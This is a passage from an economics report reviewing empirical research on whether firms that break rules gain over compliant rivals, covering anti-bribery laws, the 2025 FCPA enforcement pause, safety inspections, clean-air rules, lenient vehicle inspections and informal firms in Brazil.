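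Researchers have studied this most often with bribery, where honest firms ought to lose the most business. A company that skimps on safety can undercut its rivals by a few per cent, but one that bribes an official for a contract takes the whole contract from the honest bidders.

### American companies after 1977

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 forbids American companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. Few of their foreign competitors faced a similar law for the next twenty years. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, measured American activity in bribe-prone countries by direct investment, aircraft exports, joint ventures and capital per worker. Taken together, these measures showed a sharp fall after the law passed. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important.

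Studies of exports found much less. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, found no sign that the law had hurt American industry's competitive position, and Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on US Exports*, found at most a small loss. Most exports don't need an official's approval, so the loss of some large government contracts could easily be too small to detect in the totals. Hines's measures are closer to the deals that bribes influence, but they rest on a single legal change, so anything else that drove American companies out of corrupt countries in those years would look like an effect of the law.

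The fall is also surprising because the authorities seldom enforced the law. Zeume (2016), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, cites a count of 143 enforcement actions for foreign bribery against listed companies between 1978 and early 2013, about four a year. A company that cared only about its expected profit would have ignored a risk that small. But the law also threatens executives themselves with prison, and some managers presumably obey laws without working out the odds.

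The US government tried to remove this handicap by getting other countries to adopt the same restrictions. It lobbied for the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and all OECD members and eight other countries have since adopted similar laws. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, cite evidence that companies bribed less where governments enforced the convention, but that companies from places outside it, such as China and Singapore, responded by paying more bribes. If so, total bribery fell by less than bribery by the signatories' companies did.

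### The UK Bribery Act

Britain signed the convention but did little about it. In June 2008 the OECD's working group complained that Britain had not taken a single foreign bribery case to court. The government put forward a draft law on 25 March 2009 that was much harsher than investors expected, with unlimited fines and a new offence of failing to prevent bribery.

Zeume studied how share prices moved over that day and the next. He couldn't observe bribes, so he scored 1,097 British companies by where they had subsidiaries, using country corruption ratings from the campaign group Transparency International. A company with seven subsidiaries in Britain scored 2.3, and one with six in Britain and one in Russia scored 3.1. A score 0.8 higher went with a return about 0.7 percentage points lower, or a loss of $12.9 million for the average company.

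If the seven subsidiaries are equally valuable, the Russian one is a seventh of the company, so the loss is about 5 per cent of the Russian business. That is noticeable, but it doesn't suggest investors thought a British company could do no business in Russia without bribes.

Zeume looked at foreign companies that competed with British ones outside the OECD and were not covered by the new law because they had no British subsidiary. Their shares rose by about 0.5 per cent relative to those of comparable companies. The gain was nearly 1 per cent for competitors based outside the OECD, where anti-bribery laws were weakest.

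Sales moved the same way. After the law took effect in July 2011, British companies' revenue outside the OECD grew about 12 percentage points less than that of foreign companies, and in the 50 most corrupt countries the gap was 28 points. British companies' revenue outside the OECD still rose after 2008, and on average they became slightly more exposed to corrupt countries, but more slowly than foreign companies did.

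An honest company might also have pulled back, because the law makes it answerable for its local partners and requires internal controls that cost money even if nobody in the company has ever paid a bribe. Zeume partly addresses this by looking at foreign companies with a British subsidiary, which could be punished for bribery but did not have to set up the controls. Those active in corrupt countries also lost value. The subsidiaries that stayed open also grew more slowly, which would be odd if the law had only raised legal costs. Neither result rules out the possibility that some companies stopped bidding for risky contracts because they feared what an agent might do.

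The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Share prices in March 2009 were just coming off the lows of the financial crisis, and companies exposed to corrupt countries are usually exposed to emerging markets too. Zeume found no similar pattern in the eight weeks before and after the announcement, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Kim, Rees and Sila (2020), in *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?*, found that after the same law took effect, investors accepted lower returns from British companies with a high risk of bribery, those companies' internal controls improved, and their shares became easier to trade. Zeume's result can also be true, because a company that gives up some doubtful contracts becomes smaller and safer, and its total value falls if the lost profits outweigh the benefit of lower risk.

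### What a bribe earns

Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2012), in *How much do firms pay as bribes*, collected 166 prominent bribery cases at 107 listed companies. According to Kim and colleagues, the study found that each dollar of bribes brought the average company $11. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2019) compared the benefits and costs of bribery for companies that faced US enforcement. Kim and colleagues report that projects won with bribes remained profitable even after expected penalties and reputational losses.

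Zeume reports that an earlier version of the Karpoff study found that prosecution cost companies more than their contracts were worth, but only when prosecutors added charges of financial fraud. A company that bribed but kept honest accounts could therefore still profit after being prosecuted. Few companies can do that for long, because they have to record bribes as something else.

Both samples contain only bribes that came to light, so they miss the undiscovered ones, which presumably paid best. Zeume points out that they also leave out bribes that won nothing, which would lower the average return if included.

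### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to open no new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days while it revised its enforcement guidelines. He argued that the law put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. Investors had not expected the order, so Crippa and colleagues could use it to test his claim. If the law handicaps every multinational, all of their shares should have risen, but if it mainly hurts companies that bribe, only the shares of likely bribers should have risen.

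There is no list of companies that bribe, so the researchers studied 261 companies with shares traded in the United States that had been through an FCPA investigation or enforcement action. In their data, more than 40 per cent of actions were followed by another against the same company within ten years. The researchers compared these companies with 236 others that had no such record but were similar in size, industry and foreign reach. Companies in both groups operated in 18 or 19 foreign countries on average.

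On the day of the order, shares of past targets of FCPA enforcement returned 0.69 percentage points more than expected. The average company gained about $160 million, slightly more than the average FCPA fine, and the whole group gained about $39 billion. The matched companies' shares did not react to the order that day or over the rest of the week.

This is evidence against the claim that the law handicaps all multinationals, though Crippa and colleagues go too far in taking it to rule the claim out. They estimated each company's expected return from the shares of 411 large American companies with no FCPA record, many of which are also multinationals. If the order had raised the share prices of all multinationals, it would also have raised this benchmark, which would have hidden part of the matched companies' gain.

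The order also did not repeal the FCPA. Prosecutors have five years to bring a bribery case, so a bribe paid in 2025 could lead to charges under the next president. Axios' *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* quotes a defence lawyer who expected private companies to take more risks but thought large public ones were unlikely to change. It made little sense for a company to dismiss its compliance staff for a 180-day pause, so investors had little reason to expect savings at the matched firms.

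Foreign companies gained too, and Toyota, Siemens and HSBC were among the largest winners. The FCPA can apply to foreign companies if, for instance, they list shares in the United States, and Axios reported that nine of the ten biggest prosecutions had been of foreign companies.

#### Future bribes or old ones

The 0.69 points could mean that investors expected past targets to start bribing again and win more business, or that they expected these companies to escape punishment for bribes already paid. Escaping punishment would make the companies richer but no more competitive, because those bribes have already won their contracts.

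One result fits the second reading well. Twelve of the 261 companies had disclosed an FCPA investigation that was still open, and their shares gained 4.2 points over the week, far more than the rest. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) records that the Department of Justice then ended several older settlements early, including those of ABB and Honeywell. The matched companies' shares did not fall, which also supports this reading. These companies worked in the same industries as the past targets, so investors who expected a new wave of bribery should have expected them to lose some contracts.

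But the twelve companies account for only about a fifth of the group's gain over the week, counting each company equally. Relief from fines seems too small to explain the rest. If a past target has a 40 per cent chance of another case within ten years and the average fine is $150 million, the expected fine is $60 million, well under the $160 million gain. Lawyers' fees, outside monitors and the small chance of a fine in the billions would explain some of the difference. Some of the gain probably came from investors expecting more future business, though nobody can say how much.

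The longer-run estimate is harder to believe. It puts the average past target's gain more than a month after the order at about $6.5 billion, or some $1.7 trillion across the group. That is about forty times the gain on the day of the order, and far more than the companies could save in fines. Other news that spring must have affected the two groups of companies differently.

#### Enforcement in late 2026

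The pause lasted four months. On 9 June 2025 the department issued guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, threats to national security or harm to American companies, according to The Race to the Bottom's *A New Day for Foreign Bribery Cases*. It lifted the pause the next day (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

Enforcement against companies has stayed far below its earlier level. The department brought seven FCPA actions in 2025, two of them against companies, the fewest since the law firm WilmerHale began counting in 2010. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* gives an average of more than 40 a year for Trump's first term. The SEC used to bring its own bribery cases but had brought none in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA 2026 Year in Preview* reports that the SEC's specialist bribery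 unit seems to have dissolved. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC's actions against public companies for all offences, not only bribery, fell by 71 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year.

But prosecutions haven't stopped. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department reached a deferred prosecution agreement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, over foreign bribes. Individuals still face prison. Two former executives pleaded guilty to FCPA conspiracies in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

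The new guidelines change which firms the law binds as well as how often it does so. In May 2026 prosecutors asked a court to drop charges against the Indian businessman Gautam Adani and others over an alleged $250 million in bribes for solar contracts. Arnold & Porter report that one of the prosecutors' reasons was that the alleged conduct had no effect on American companies. Prosecutors now prioritise bribes that take business from American bidders, and may not prioritise those that harm only Indian electricity customers. The following month the US Trade Representative listed Brazil's weak enforcement against bribery among its grounds for a 25 per cent tariff. The US government evidently still believes that lax enforcement gives a country's companies an advantage.

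It will take years to learn whether companies now bribe more, because bribery cases can take that long to resolve. One of the October pleas concerned a contract that Brazil's state mint awarded in 2008. The other came from a sales manager whose employer had settled its own case in 2012.

### Safety inspections by lottery

Laws against bribery start to apply to everyone in a country at once, so other events can always confuse the comparison. Random selection removes that problem, and California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random from a list of those in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

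The same law applied to every workplace, but the inspected ones had to correct their violations while their competitors could go on ignoring theirs. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others (confidence interval about 2 to 16 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, worsened credit ratings or made employers more likely to close.

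This is the best-designed test of the selection argument in the literature on companies, and its result goes against the argument. But the test is narrow, because an inspection only forces a firm to fix whatever the inspector notices, which may cost a few thousand dollars for a machine guard and some training. The study doesn't compare firms that obey every safety rule with firms that obey none. With about 800 workplaces, it would probably also have missed a 1 or 2 per cent drop in sales among the ordinary ups and downs of business, and the calculations earlier in this report assumed a 2 per cent handicap.

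### Clean air and plant productivity

Air pollution rules allow a comparison on a much larger scale. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must impose stricter rules on polluting factories if their air fails national standards, so two plants in the same industry can face different rules depending on where they are.

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million annual plant records from 1972 to 1993. Among polluting plants that stayed open, those under stricter rules were about 2.6 per cent less productive. The productivity measure counts scrubbers and the staff who run them as inputs but doesn't count cleaner air as output, so some measured loss is almost inevitable.

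The researchers thought the estimated productivity loss of 2.6 per cent was too low. Regulated plants raised their prices, which makes a plant look more productive when its output is measured in dollars. The rules also pushed some weak plants to close, which raised the average productivity of those that remained. After correcting for both, the researchers estimated a loss of 4.8 per cent. They put the cost to manufacturers at about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 per cent of the sector's profits. Ozone rules caused especially large losses, while carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise productivity, particularly at oil refineries.

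A 4.8 per cent handicap is serious in an industry with 5 per cent margins, though plants passed some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. The handicap is much smaller than the usual productivity gaps between plants in the same industry, and even if unregulated plants turned their whole advantage into faster growth, they would need decades to take over a market.

### Why the answers differ

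| Rule | Firms it bound | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| US bribery law, 1977 (Hines) | American companies | Sharp fall in activity in bribe-prone countries |
| UK Bribery Act (Zeume) | British companies | About 0.7% of value for the more exposed; 12 points less revenue growth outside the OECD |
| California safety inspections (Levine and colleagues) | Inspected workplaces | No detectable loss of jobs, sales or survival |
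| US clean air rules (Greenstone and colleagues) | Polluting plants in counties with dirty air | 2.6 to 4.8% of productivity |

These figures are in different units, and a loss of revenue growth is not the same as a loss of profit, but their order of size is clear enough. Obeying anti-bribery law lost companies a noticeable amount of business in particular places, clean air rules lowered productivity by a few per cent, and safety inspections cost too little to measure.

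Much of the difference comes from who bears the harm when a firm breaks the rule. An injured worker costs the employer money through insurance premiums, lost days and hiring a replacement, so a firm that makes its workplace safer gets some of its spending back. Many of the violations that inspectors find probably result from neglect rather than strategy. A factory that cleans its smoke gets almost nothing back, because the benefit goes to people downwind. A company that stops bribing loses the contract and gets nothing back from the foreign taxpayers it no longer cheats.

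The harm to compliant firms also depends on how their rivals break the rules. Neglecting worker safety or pollution control lowers a firm's costs a little on everything it sells, and a compliant competitor can make up the difference with better machines or management. In a corrupt tender, however, a better product may not be enough to win. Crippa and colleagues note that how much anti-bribery law handicaps a firm probably depends on whether bribes are the only way into a market. Where officials also care about price and quality, an honest company can win some of the time.

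Even for bribery, these studies find that honest companies lose business, but not that they disappear. Just after the draft law came out, British companies opened subsidiaries in OECD countries faster than foreign companies did, so some of them may have shifted their growth to places where bribes matter less. A road builder in a country where every contract requires a bribe can't shift its growth abroad as a multinational can, and studies of listed British and American companies include no firms like it.

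## Whether more competition brings more misconduct

Studies of bribery law and inspections compare firms that must follow a rule with rivals that escape it. Researchers can also keep the rules the same and vary the number or strength of a firm's rivals. If breaking rules helps firms win, misconduct should be more common where competition is tougher, because a firm that can lose its customers to a cheat has more reason to cheat too. In Shleifer's version of this prediction, an owner gives up his scruples when a competitor undercuts him. The prediction holds clearly for car inspections and less clearly for taxes, but it appears to fail for listed American companies.

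### Emissions tests in New York

Many American states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages. The garages inspect on the state's behalf, but they are paid by drivers, who want to pass. New York also fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars.

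Inspection stations with more rivals nearby passed a slightly larger share of cars. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, one more rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival probably had about three times that effect.

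Leniency is profitable because it brings drivers back. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and most stations also repair cars. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit for the garage, while a test brought in $27 at most. The risk of losing a licence was low. In 2010 the state revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109, together under 2 per cent of stations.

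Areas with many garages differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where rivals shouldn't matter. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and these stations did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Extra rivals also made no difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

The test rules made another check possible. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that come back only after a good deal of driving. The state let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two of these indicators unset and newer cars with only one, so cheating this way was easier on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had no effect on the newer ones. That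 difference is hard to explain except by cheating.

New stations reacted about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. They had reason to worry, since 40 per cent of entrants closed in their first year and another 34 per cent in their second. Bennett and colleagues measured pass rates, not whether strict stations were more likely to close, so their results are evidence that competition changes how stations behave, but not that it drives honest ones out of business. They caution that the results do not definitively prove causation, because the amount of competition in an area is not random.

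### When a second station opens in Chile

Chile offers a cleaner test because its government decides how many inspection stations each town has. Companies bid for the right to operate, and the winning bid sets the price of an inspection. Stations may not repair cars or advertise. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied 13 local markets where the government added a competing station between 2015 and 2024, mostly because the number of cars had grown. They followed the same cars, all at least ten years old, at the same stations before and after the new station opened.

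When a competitor entered, a car's chance of passing inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates for the emissions and safety parts each rose by about 5 points. Because 90 per cent of cars had passed the emissions part before entry, stations now rejected only about half as many polluting cars. The rise started about six months before the new station opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes before they had a local competitor. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimates were smaller and noisier without adjusting for each station's own trend.

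Nearly all of the effect came from going from one station to two. This may explain why Bennett and colleagues found such a small effect in New York, where most drivers already had a choice of stations. Barahona and colleagues applied the same method to Santiago, which has dozens of stations, and found virtually no effect, despite other evidence of cheating in the city.

A single operator has no reason to cheat, since drivers have nowhere else to go. Two stations would also be better off if both stayed honest, because they share a fixed number of cars, but an example based on the researchers' model shows why they may not. Suppose the stations split 100 cars evenly at $20 a test, so each takes in $1,000. One starts passing every car and attracts 60, while the other 40 drivers prefer the shorter queue at the honest station. If the risk of losing its licence costs the lenient station $3 a car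 on average, it earns 60 × $17 = $1,020, and the honest station earns $800. The honest station then does better by cheating too, since it wins back its half of the cars and earns 50 × $17 = $850. With both cheating, each station earns $150 less than when both were honest.

If cheating costs $3.50 a car, the two stations can settle on both being honest or both cheating. A station that cheats alone earns $990, less than the $1,000 it makes when both are honest, but if its rival cheats, it earns $825 by cheating too and $800 by staying honest. If cheating costs more than $4 a car, a station earns more by being honest whatever its rival does. With two stations, the model never settles with one honest and one cheating, so a cheating station leads its rival to cheat too instead of driving it out. With many stations, honest and cheating ones can coexist, because one more lenient station attracts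 few extra drivers.

Government agents in Chile already visit each station about once a week, yet the ministry has ended only three concessions in ten years for issuing certificates without inspecting the cars. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each market to a single operator, chosen by competitive bidding. In a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), they report that this lowers approval rates without making the service worse. Their April version based the recommendation on towns that gained a station, and on a calculation that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be with single operators. That calculation assumes a station would become strict again once its rivals had gone. This is plausible, but drivers and mechanics may have got used to easy passes.

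### Hidden profits in China

A manufacturer that avoids tax has more money to spend on competing, and its customers don't care whether it pays. *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Cai and Liu, 2009) found that Chinese industrial firms in more competitive environments avoided more tax.

*Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, a working paper by Cai, Liu and Xiao, estimated firms' true profit, which nobody can observe, by subtracting the cost of inputs from the value of output. It then checked how closely reported profit followed this estimate, using data on more than 20,000 large and medium-sized firms from 1995 to 2002. A firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18 per cent less profit than an otherwise identical firm in an average industry. Firms that faced higher tax rates or had trouble borrowing also hid more profit.

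The method works only if competition doesn't change the link between the two measures of profit for reasons other than profit hiding, and it might. Goods count as output when a firm makes them but bring in revenue only when it sells them, so if firms in crowded industries are left with more unsold stock, they will seem to be hiding profits. Cai and colleagues ran checks that supported their assumption. Their measure also includes legal ways of reducing tax, so only part of the effect is rule-breaking.

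In their model, firms reinvest the tax they save by hiding profits, and a firm that invests less than its rivals loses market share. The model therefore assumes the second premise of the selection argument, that rule-breakers turn their gains into growth, and the data on hidden profits don't test it.

### Fewer recorded violations at American companies

Listed American companies show the opposite pattern. In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues examined 8,427 of them from 2000 to 2018, or 64,173 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). They measured competitive threats by comparing the product description in a company's annual report with the changes in its rivals' descriptions, so a company scores high when its rivals' products are becoming more like its own. Data on violations came from the Violation Tracker database.

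In the third of firm-years with the weakest competitive threats, 17 per cent had at least one recorded violation, compared with 7.4 per cent in the third with the strongest. Part of that gap reflects size, because firms with a violation averaged $16 billion in assets and the others $1.7 billion. But the link remained after controlling for size, debt, profitability and industry. An increase of one standard deviation in competitive threats was associated with penalties roughly 30 per cent lower.

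Chen and colleagues argue that competition makes getting caught more damaging, because customers, staff and investors can more easily go elsewhere. They found that sales grew more slowly at firms with a violation than at firms without one, by about 18 percentage points in competitive markets and by 1.4 points in less competitive ones.

Customers are unlikely to have caused an 18-point gap. Workplace safety cases made up two fifths of the violations, with an average penalty of about $32,000, and few customers would hear about such cases. In competitive markets, the growth gap was about 17 points for both violations that harmed customers and environmental violations, although cheated customers have far more reason to leave. A more likely explanation is that competitive markets contain many young, fast-growing firms with few factories to inspect. Firms without violations grew about 18 points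 faster in competitive markets than elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

Share prices are better evidence because they allow each company to be compared with itself. In the most competitive third of firms, shares lost about 1.5 per cent in the 30 days after the announcement of a violation that harmed customers. In the least competitive third they lost 0.3 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Environmental violations had no clear effect in either group, as in the earlier share-price studies of pollution.

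#### Cause and enforcement

Chen and colleagues "remain cautious about making causal claims", but they tried to get closer to a causal estimate by studying 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which expose domestic firms to foreign rivals. After a cut, penalties at the affected firms fell by about 18 per cent relative to other firms. However, compared with three years before the cut, these firms' penalties already appeared to be about 15 per cent lower in the two years before it, and were 20 to 30 per cent lower afterwards. The earlier difference could be chance, but it weakens the evidence that the tariff cuts caused the fall. Penalties may also have fallen because firms facing cheap imports closed American factories, leaving fewer sites where violations could occur.

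The results also depend on which companies get inspected. The researchers assume a company broke no rules in a given year if Violation Tracker lists no violations for it, although Soltes found that the database missed nearly all the violations that three large companies had confirmed internally. If agencies concentrate on established firms with railways, refineries and large factories, firms in fast-changing markets will look well behaved. Consumer protection cases made up less than 1 per cent of the violations, so the data provide little evidence on whether competition deters firms from cheating their customers.

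Firms under more competitive pressure also reported fewer injuries per hour worked and were less often defendants in federal civil lawsuits, and neither measure depends on inspectors. Employers count their own injuries, so a firm that hides violations may hide injuries too. Still, the inspection, injury and lawsuit data agree, and it would be odd if competition made listed companies behave much worse and none of the three showed it.

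### Forty-five experiments on competition and morality

Experiments let researchers assign competition at random, but earlier ones gave conflicting results, partly because teams defined competition and moral behaviour differently. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore had 45 teams each design an online experiment on the same question, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments.

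In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer, so they could earn more by lying. Half of them could also win a 70 pence bonus by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, people competed for a £10 prize at a dull task on a screen, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

The pooled experiments showed that competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If half of people would cheat without competition, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 54 per cent. Seven of the 45 designs produced at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two showed that it improved behaviour, and the other 36 showed no clear effect.

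The true effect also varied across designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues could explain little of this variation. For example, whether cheating helped people win made no clear difference, although the experiment had limited power to detect such differences.

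The participants in these experiments were strangers playing for small sums, without regulators or customers, so the results can't predict what a garage or a steel company will do. But they suggest that competition has little direct effect on people's morals. The Chilean stations changed their behavior far more, probably because an honest station stood to lose its drivers.

### Violations that customers want

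These findings might be consistent if competition simply pushes firms to please their customers. It would then encourage violations that customers want, such as an easy pass on an emissions test, and discourage those that harm them, such as fraud. The luxury cars in New York fit this idea, because garages were not more lenient to customers who were unlikely to leave. Two legal practices that Bennett and colleagues describe also fit. Liver-transplant centres with more competitors exaggerated how ill their patients were, which moved those patients up the waiting list. Bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market, which suited the bond issuers who pay for the ratings but gave investors worse information.

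The other findings fit less well:

| Violation | What it does to the customer | With more competition |
|---|---|---|
| Passing polluting cars (Bennett and colleagues; Barahona and colleagues) | Saves a repair bill | More common |
| Passing unsafe cars (Barahona and colleagues) | Saves a repair bill but may put the driver at risk | More common |
| Hiding profits from the tax authority (Cai and colleagues) | Nothing directly | More common |
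| Cheating or endangering customers (Chen and colleagues) | Harms them | Fewer recorded |
| Endangering or underpaying staff (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing directly | Fewer recorded |
| Pollution (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing directly | Fewer recorded |

A careless safety check could harm the driver, yet pass rates for safety rose as much as those for emissions. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, and suggest that drivers learn about the faults anyway and then repair the car or drive more carefully. If so, drivers lose little from a false pass, which could explain why safety pass rates rose too. But accidents have many causes, and the data might not reveal a modest increase.

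The evidence on taxes and workplace safety is harder to reconcile with the theory. Customers neither want nor suffer from either kind of violation, yet as competition increased, hiding profits became more common in China and recorded violations against staff became rarer in the United States. The American decline was also at least as strongly linked to competition for violations against staff as for those against customers, whereas the theory predicts that competition should deter cheating customers most. The two studies differ in country, period, type of firm and quality of enforcement, any of which could explain their conflicting results.

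The effect of competition also depends on whether customers can tell that they are being harmed. A shopper who learns that a product is dangerous can switch more easily when there are more brands to choose from. Fake product reviews work only because buyers don't recognise them, so a rival with honest reviews gains nothing from its honesty. Klein and Leffler's model implies that competition can even make hidden cheating worse, because it removes the profit margin that a firm would risk by cheating.

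Barahona and colleagues recommend one inspection operator per market, while Chen and colleagues wrote in *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that promoting competition could be a policy tool against misconduct. Both could be right about their own markets. A driver knows at once whether the car has passed but never sees the harm from its exhaust. Investors and large customers watch a listed company closely enough to find some of its violations and react.

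Neither study covers the trades where people most often complain that cheats undercut honest firms. In Australia, for example, the buyer of a security contract sees the price but not the guards' payslips. More bidders push the price down without helping the buyer spot underpayment, so competition there is more likely to hurt the compliant firm than to protect it.

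## Growth of rule-breaking and compliant firms compared

Competition pushed inspection stations in Chile and manufacturers in China towards misconduct, but the selection argument also requires that the cheating firms then grew. Testing this takes data on rule-breakers that no regulator has caught, which exist for a few kinds of violation. Owners of unregistered businesses answer household surveys, managers will estimate how much firms like theirs pay in bribes, and Amazon sellers recruit fake reviewers in Facebook groups that a simple search turns up.

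### Firms that never register

Economists call a business informal if it operates without registering with the authorities. Informal firms pay little or no tax and mostly ignore labour law. La Porta and Shleifer (2014), in *Informality and Development*, estimate that these firms account for 30 to 40 per cent of economic activity in the poorest countries. Owners told World Bank interviewers that firms like theirs evade about 75 per cent of their taxes. If cutting costs illegally were enough to win a market, informal firms should be outcompeting compliant ones.

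Employment grew by about 5 per cent a year at informal firms in the World Bank surveys, compared with 10 per cent at registered firms. The average informal firm had 4 employees, while the average registered firm had 126. Workers at informal firms each added only a fifth as much value as workers at registered firms, and the gap was nearly as large when La Porta and Shleifer compared informal firms with small registered ones.

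La Porta and Shleifer attribute much of this to management. Only 7 per cent of the informal firms had a manager with a college degree, against 76 per cent of the registered firms. On visits to furniture and metal workshops in Kenya and Madagascar, they saw owners selling crude goods cheaply to poor customers. Registered firms sell better goods to richer people, so on this account the two groups barely compete. Evading tax keeps a weak firm in business but doesn't make it stronger, and registered firms slowly take over as a country gets richer. La Porta and Shleifer estimate that a poor country where half the workforce is self-employed would need about 60 years to reach the rich-country level of 20 per cent, even if incomes doubled every decade.

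Registered firms seem more worried than this account implies. In the same surveys, 12.9 per cent of them named the practices of informal competitors as their biggest obstacle. Only access to finance ranked higher, while electricity, corruption and tax rates ranked lower. The share was 14.4 per cent among small registered firms and 9.9 per cent among big ones, so informal rivals may matter little to a factory with hundreds of staff but more to a workshop with ten. These figures count complaints and do not measure lost sales.

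#### Rule-breakers that could afford to comply

The averages also lump together very different firms. Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, built a model of the Brazilian economy that allows for three kinds of informal firm, and Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), in *Informality*, give the estimated share of each:

| Kind of informal firm | Share in Brazil |
|---|---|
| Too unproductive to survive if it registered | 48.8% |
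| Could survive as a registered firm but earns more by evading | 41.9% |
| Productive, but the cost of registering keeps it out | 9.3% |

These shares are estimates from a model, and nobody has counted the firms directly. If they are roughly right, about two in five informal firms break the rules because doing so is profitable, which is the reason the selection argument gives.

Informal firms don't take over partly because their savings disappear as they grow. Larger businesses are easier for inspectors to notice, and banks lend less to unregistered ones. Value-added tax can also put informal firms at a disadvantage, because a company can deduct the tax already paid when it buys from a registered supplier but not when it buys from an informal one. An informal carpenter can therefore undercut a registered one when selling a table to a family, but may have no advantage when selling fifty tables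 to a hotel.

Informal owners who do well often register. Guo and Lagos Mondragon (2026) found in *Learning in the Shadows* that about 10 per cent of informal entrepreneurs in Brazil registered within a year, compared with 27 per cent of those in the top tenth of incomes. Owners who had recently taken on staff were also more likely to register. Still, 37 per cent of all entrepreneurs in the top tenth ran informal businesses. Entrepreneurs with registered firms earned 40 per cent more than similar people with informal ones overall, but less than 4 per cent more in the top tenth.

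If the most successful informal firms leave the group by registering, the remaining ones will look stagnant, and the loss of the successful firms explains some of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent growth. La Porta and Shleifer would object that informal firms almost never register, since 91 per cent of the registered firms in their data had been registered from the start. But the World Bank's survey of registered firms covers only those with at least five employees, while nine in ten informal entrepreneurs in Brazil employ nobody. The survey would miss a plumber who works alone and registers after three years.

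Guo and Lagos Mondragon suggest that people use informality to test business ideas cheaply. Someone unsure whether an idea is any good tries it without registering, then registers if it works, because a registered firm can borrow and expand without fear of inspectors. In their model, the move to registration takes 3.6 years on average.

#### What enforcement does to them

When Guo and Lagos Mondragon simulated closer monitoring, the number of informal entrepreneurs fell by nearly 40 per cent. The total number of entrepreneurs also fell by 16 per cent, and the economy's output by more than 1 per cent, because many people who would have started informally and registered later never started a business. In Ulyssea's simulations, lower informality does not always come with higher output, and a policy can get firms to register without getting them to declare their workers.

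Enforcement gets some firms to comply. In an experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, researchers randomly assigned inspectors to informal firms. A visit raised the chance that a firm registered by 21 to 27 percentage points, whereas giving firms information about registering, or free registration and a year of an accountant's help, had no effect. This fits the estimate that many informal firms could comply but choose not to, and that few would register if it cost less.

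### Registered firms with unregistered workers

A registered firm that pays some staff off the books saves on payroll taxes while keeping its bank account and business customers. Such a firm competes directly with compliant firms, so it is a better test of the selection argument than a street workshop.

Ulyssea and colleagues review two studies of tariff cuts that exposed firms to foreign competition. In Brazil, Ponczek and Ulyssea found that registered plants were more likely to survive in regions where the authorities enforced labour law weakly, probably because they could hire off the books. In Peru, Cisneros-Acevedo found that the cuts closed the least productive informal firms but also led registered firms to hire more informal workers. The second effect was larger, so informality rose overall.

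The Brazilian result comes closer to what the selection argument predicts than anything in the data on small informal firms. When market conditions worsened, plants that could ignore the rule were more likely to survive than plants that could not. But the comparison is between regions, and regions with weak enforcement differ from others in many ways that could affect survival.

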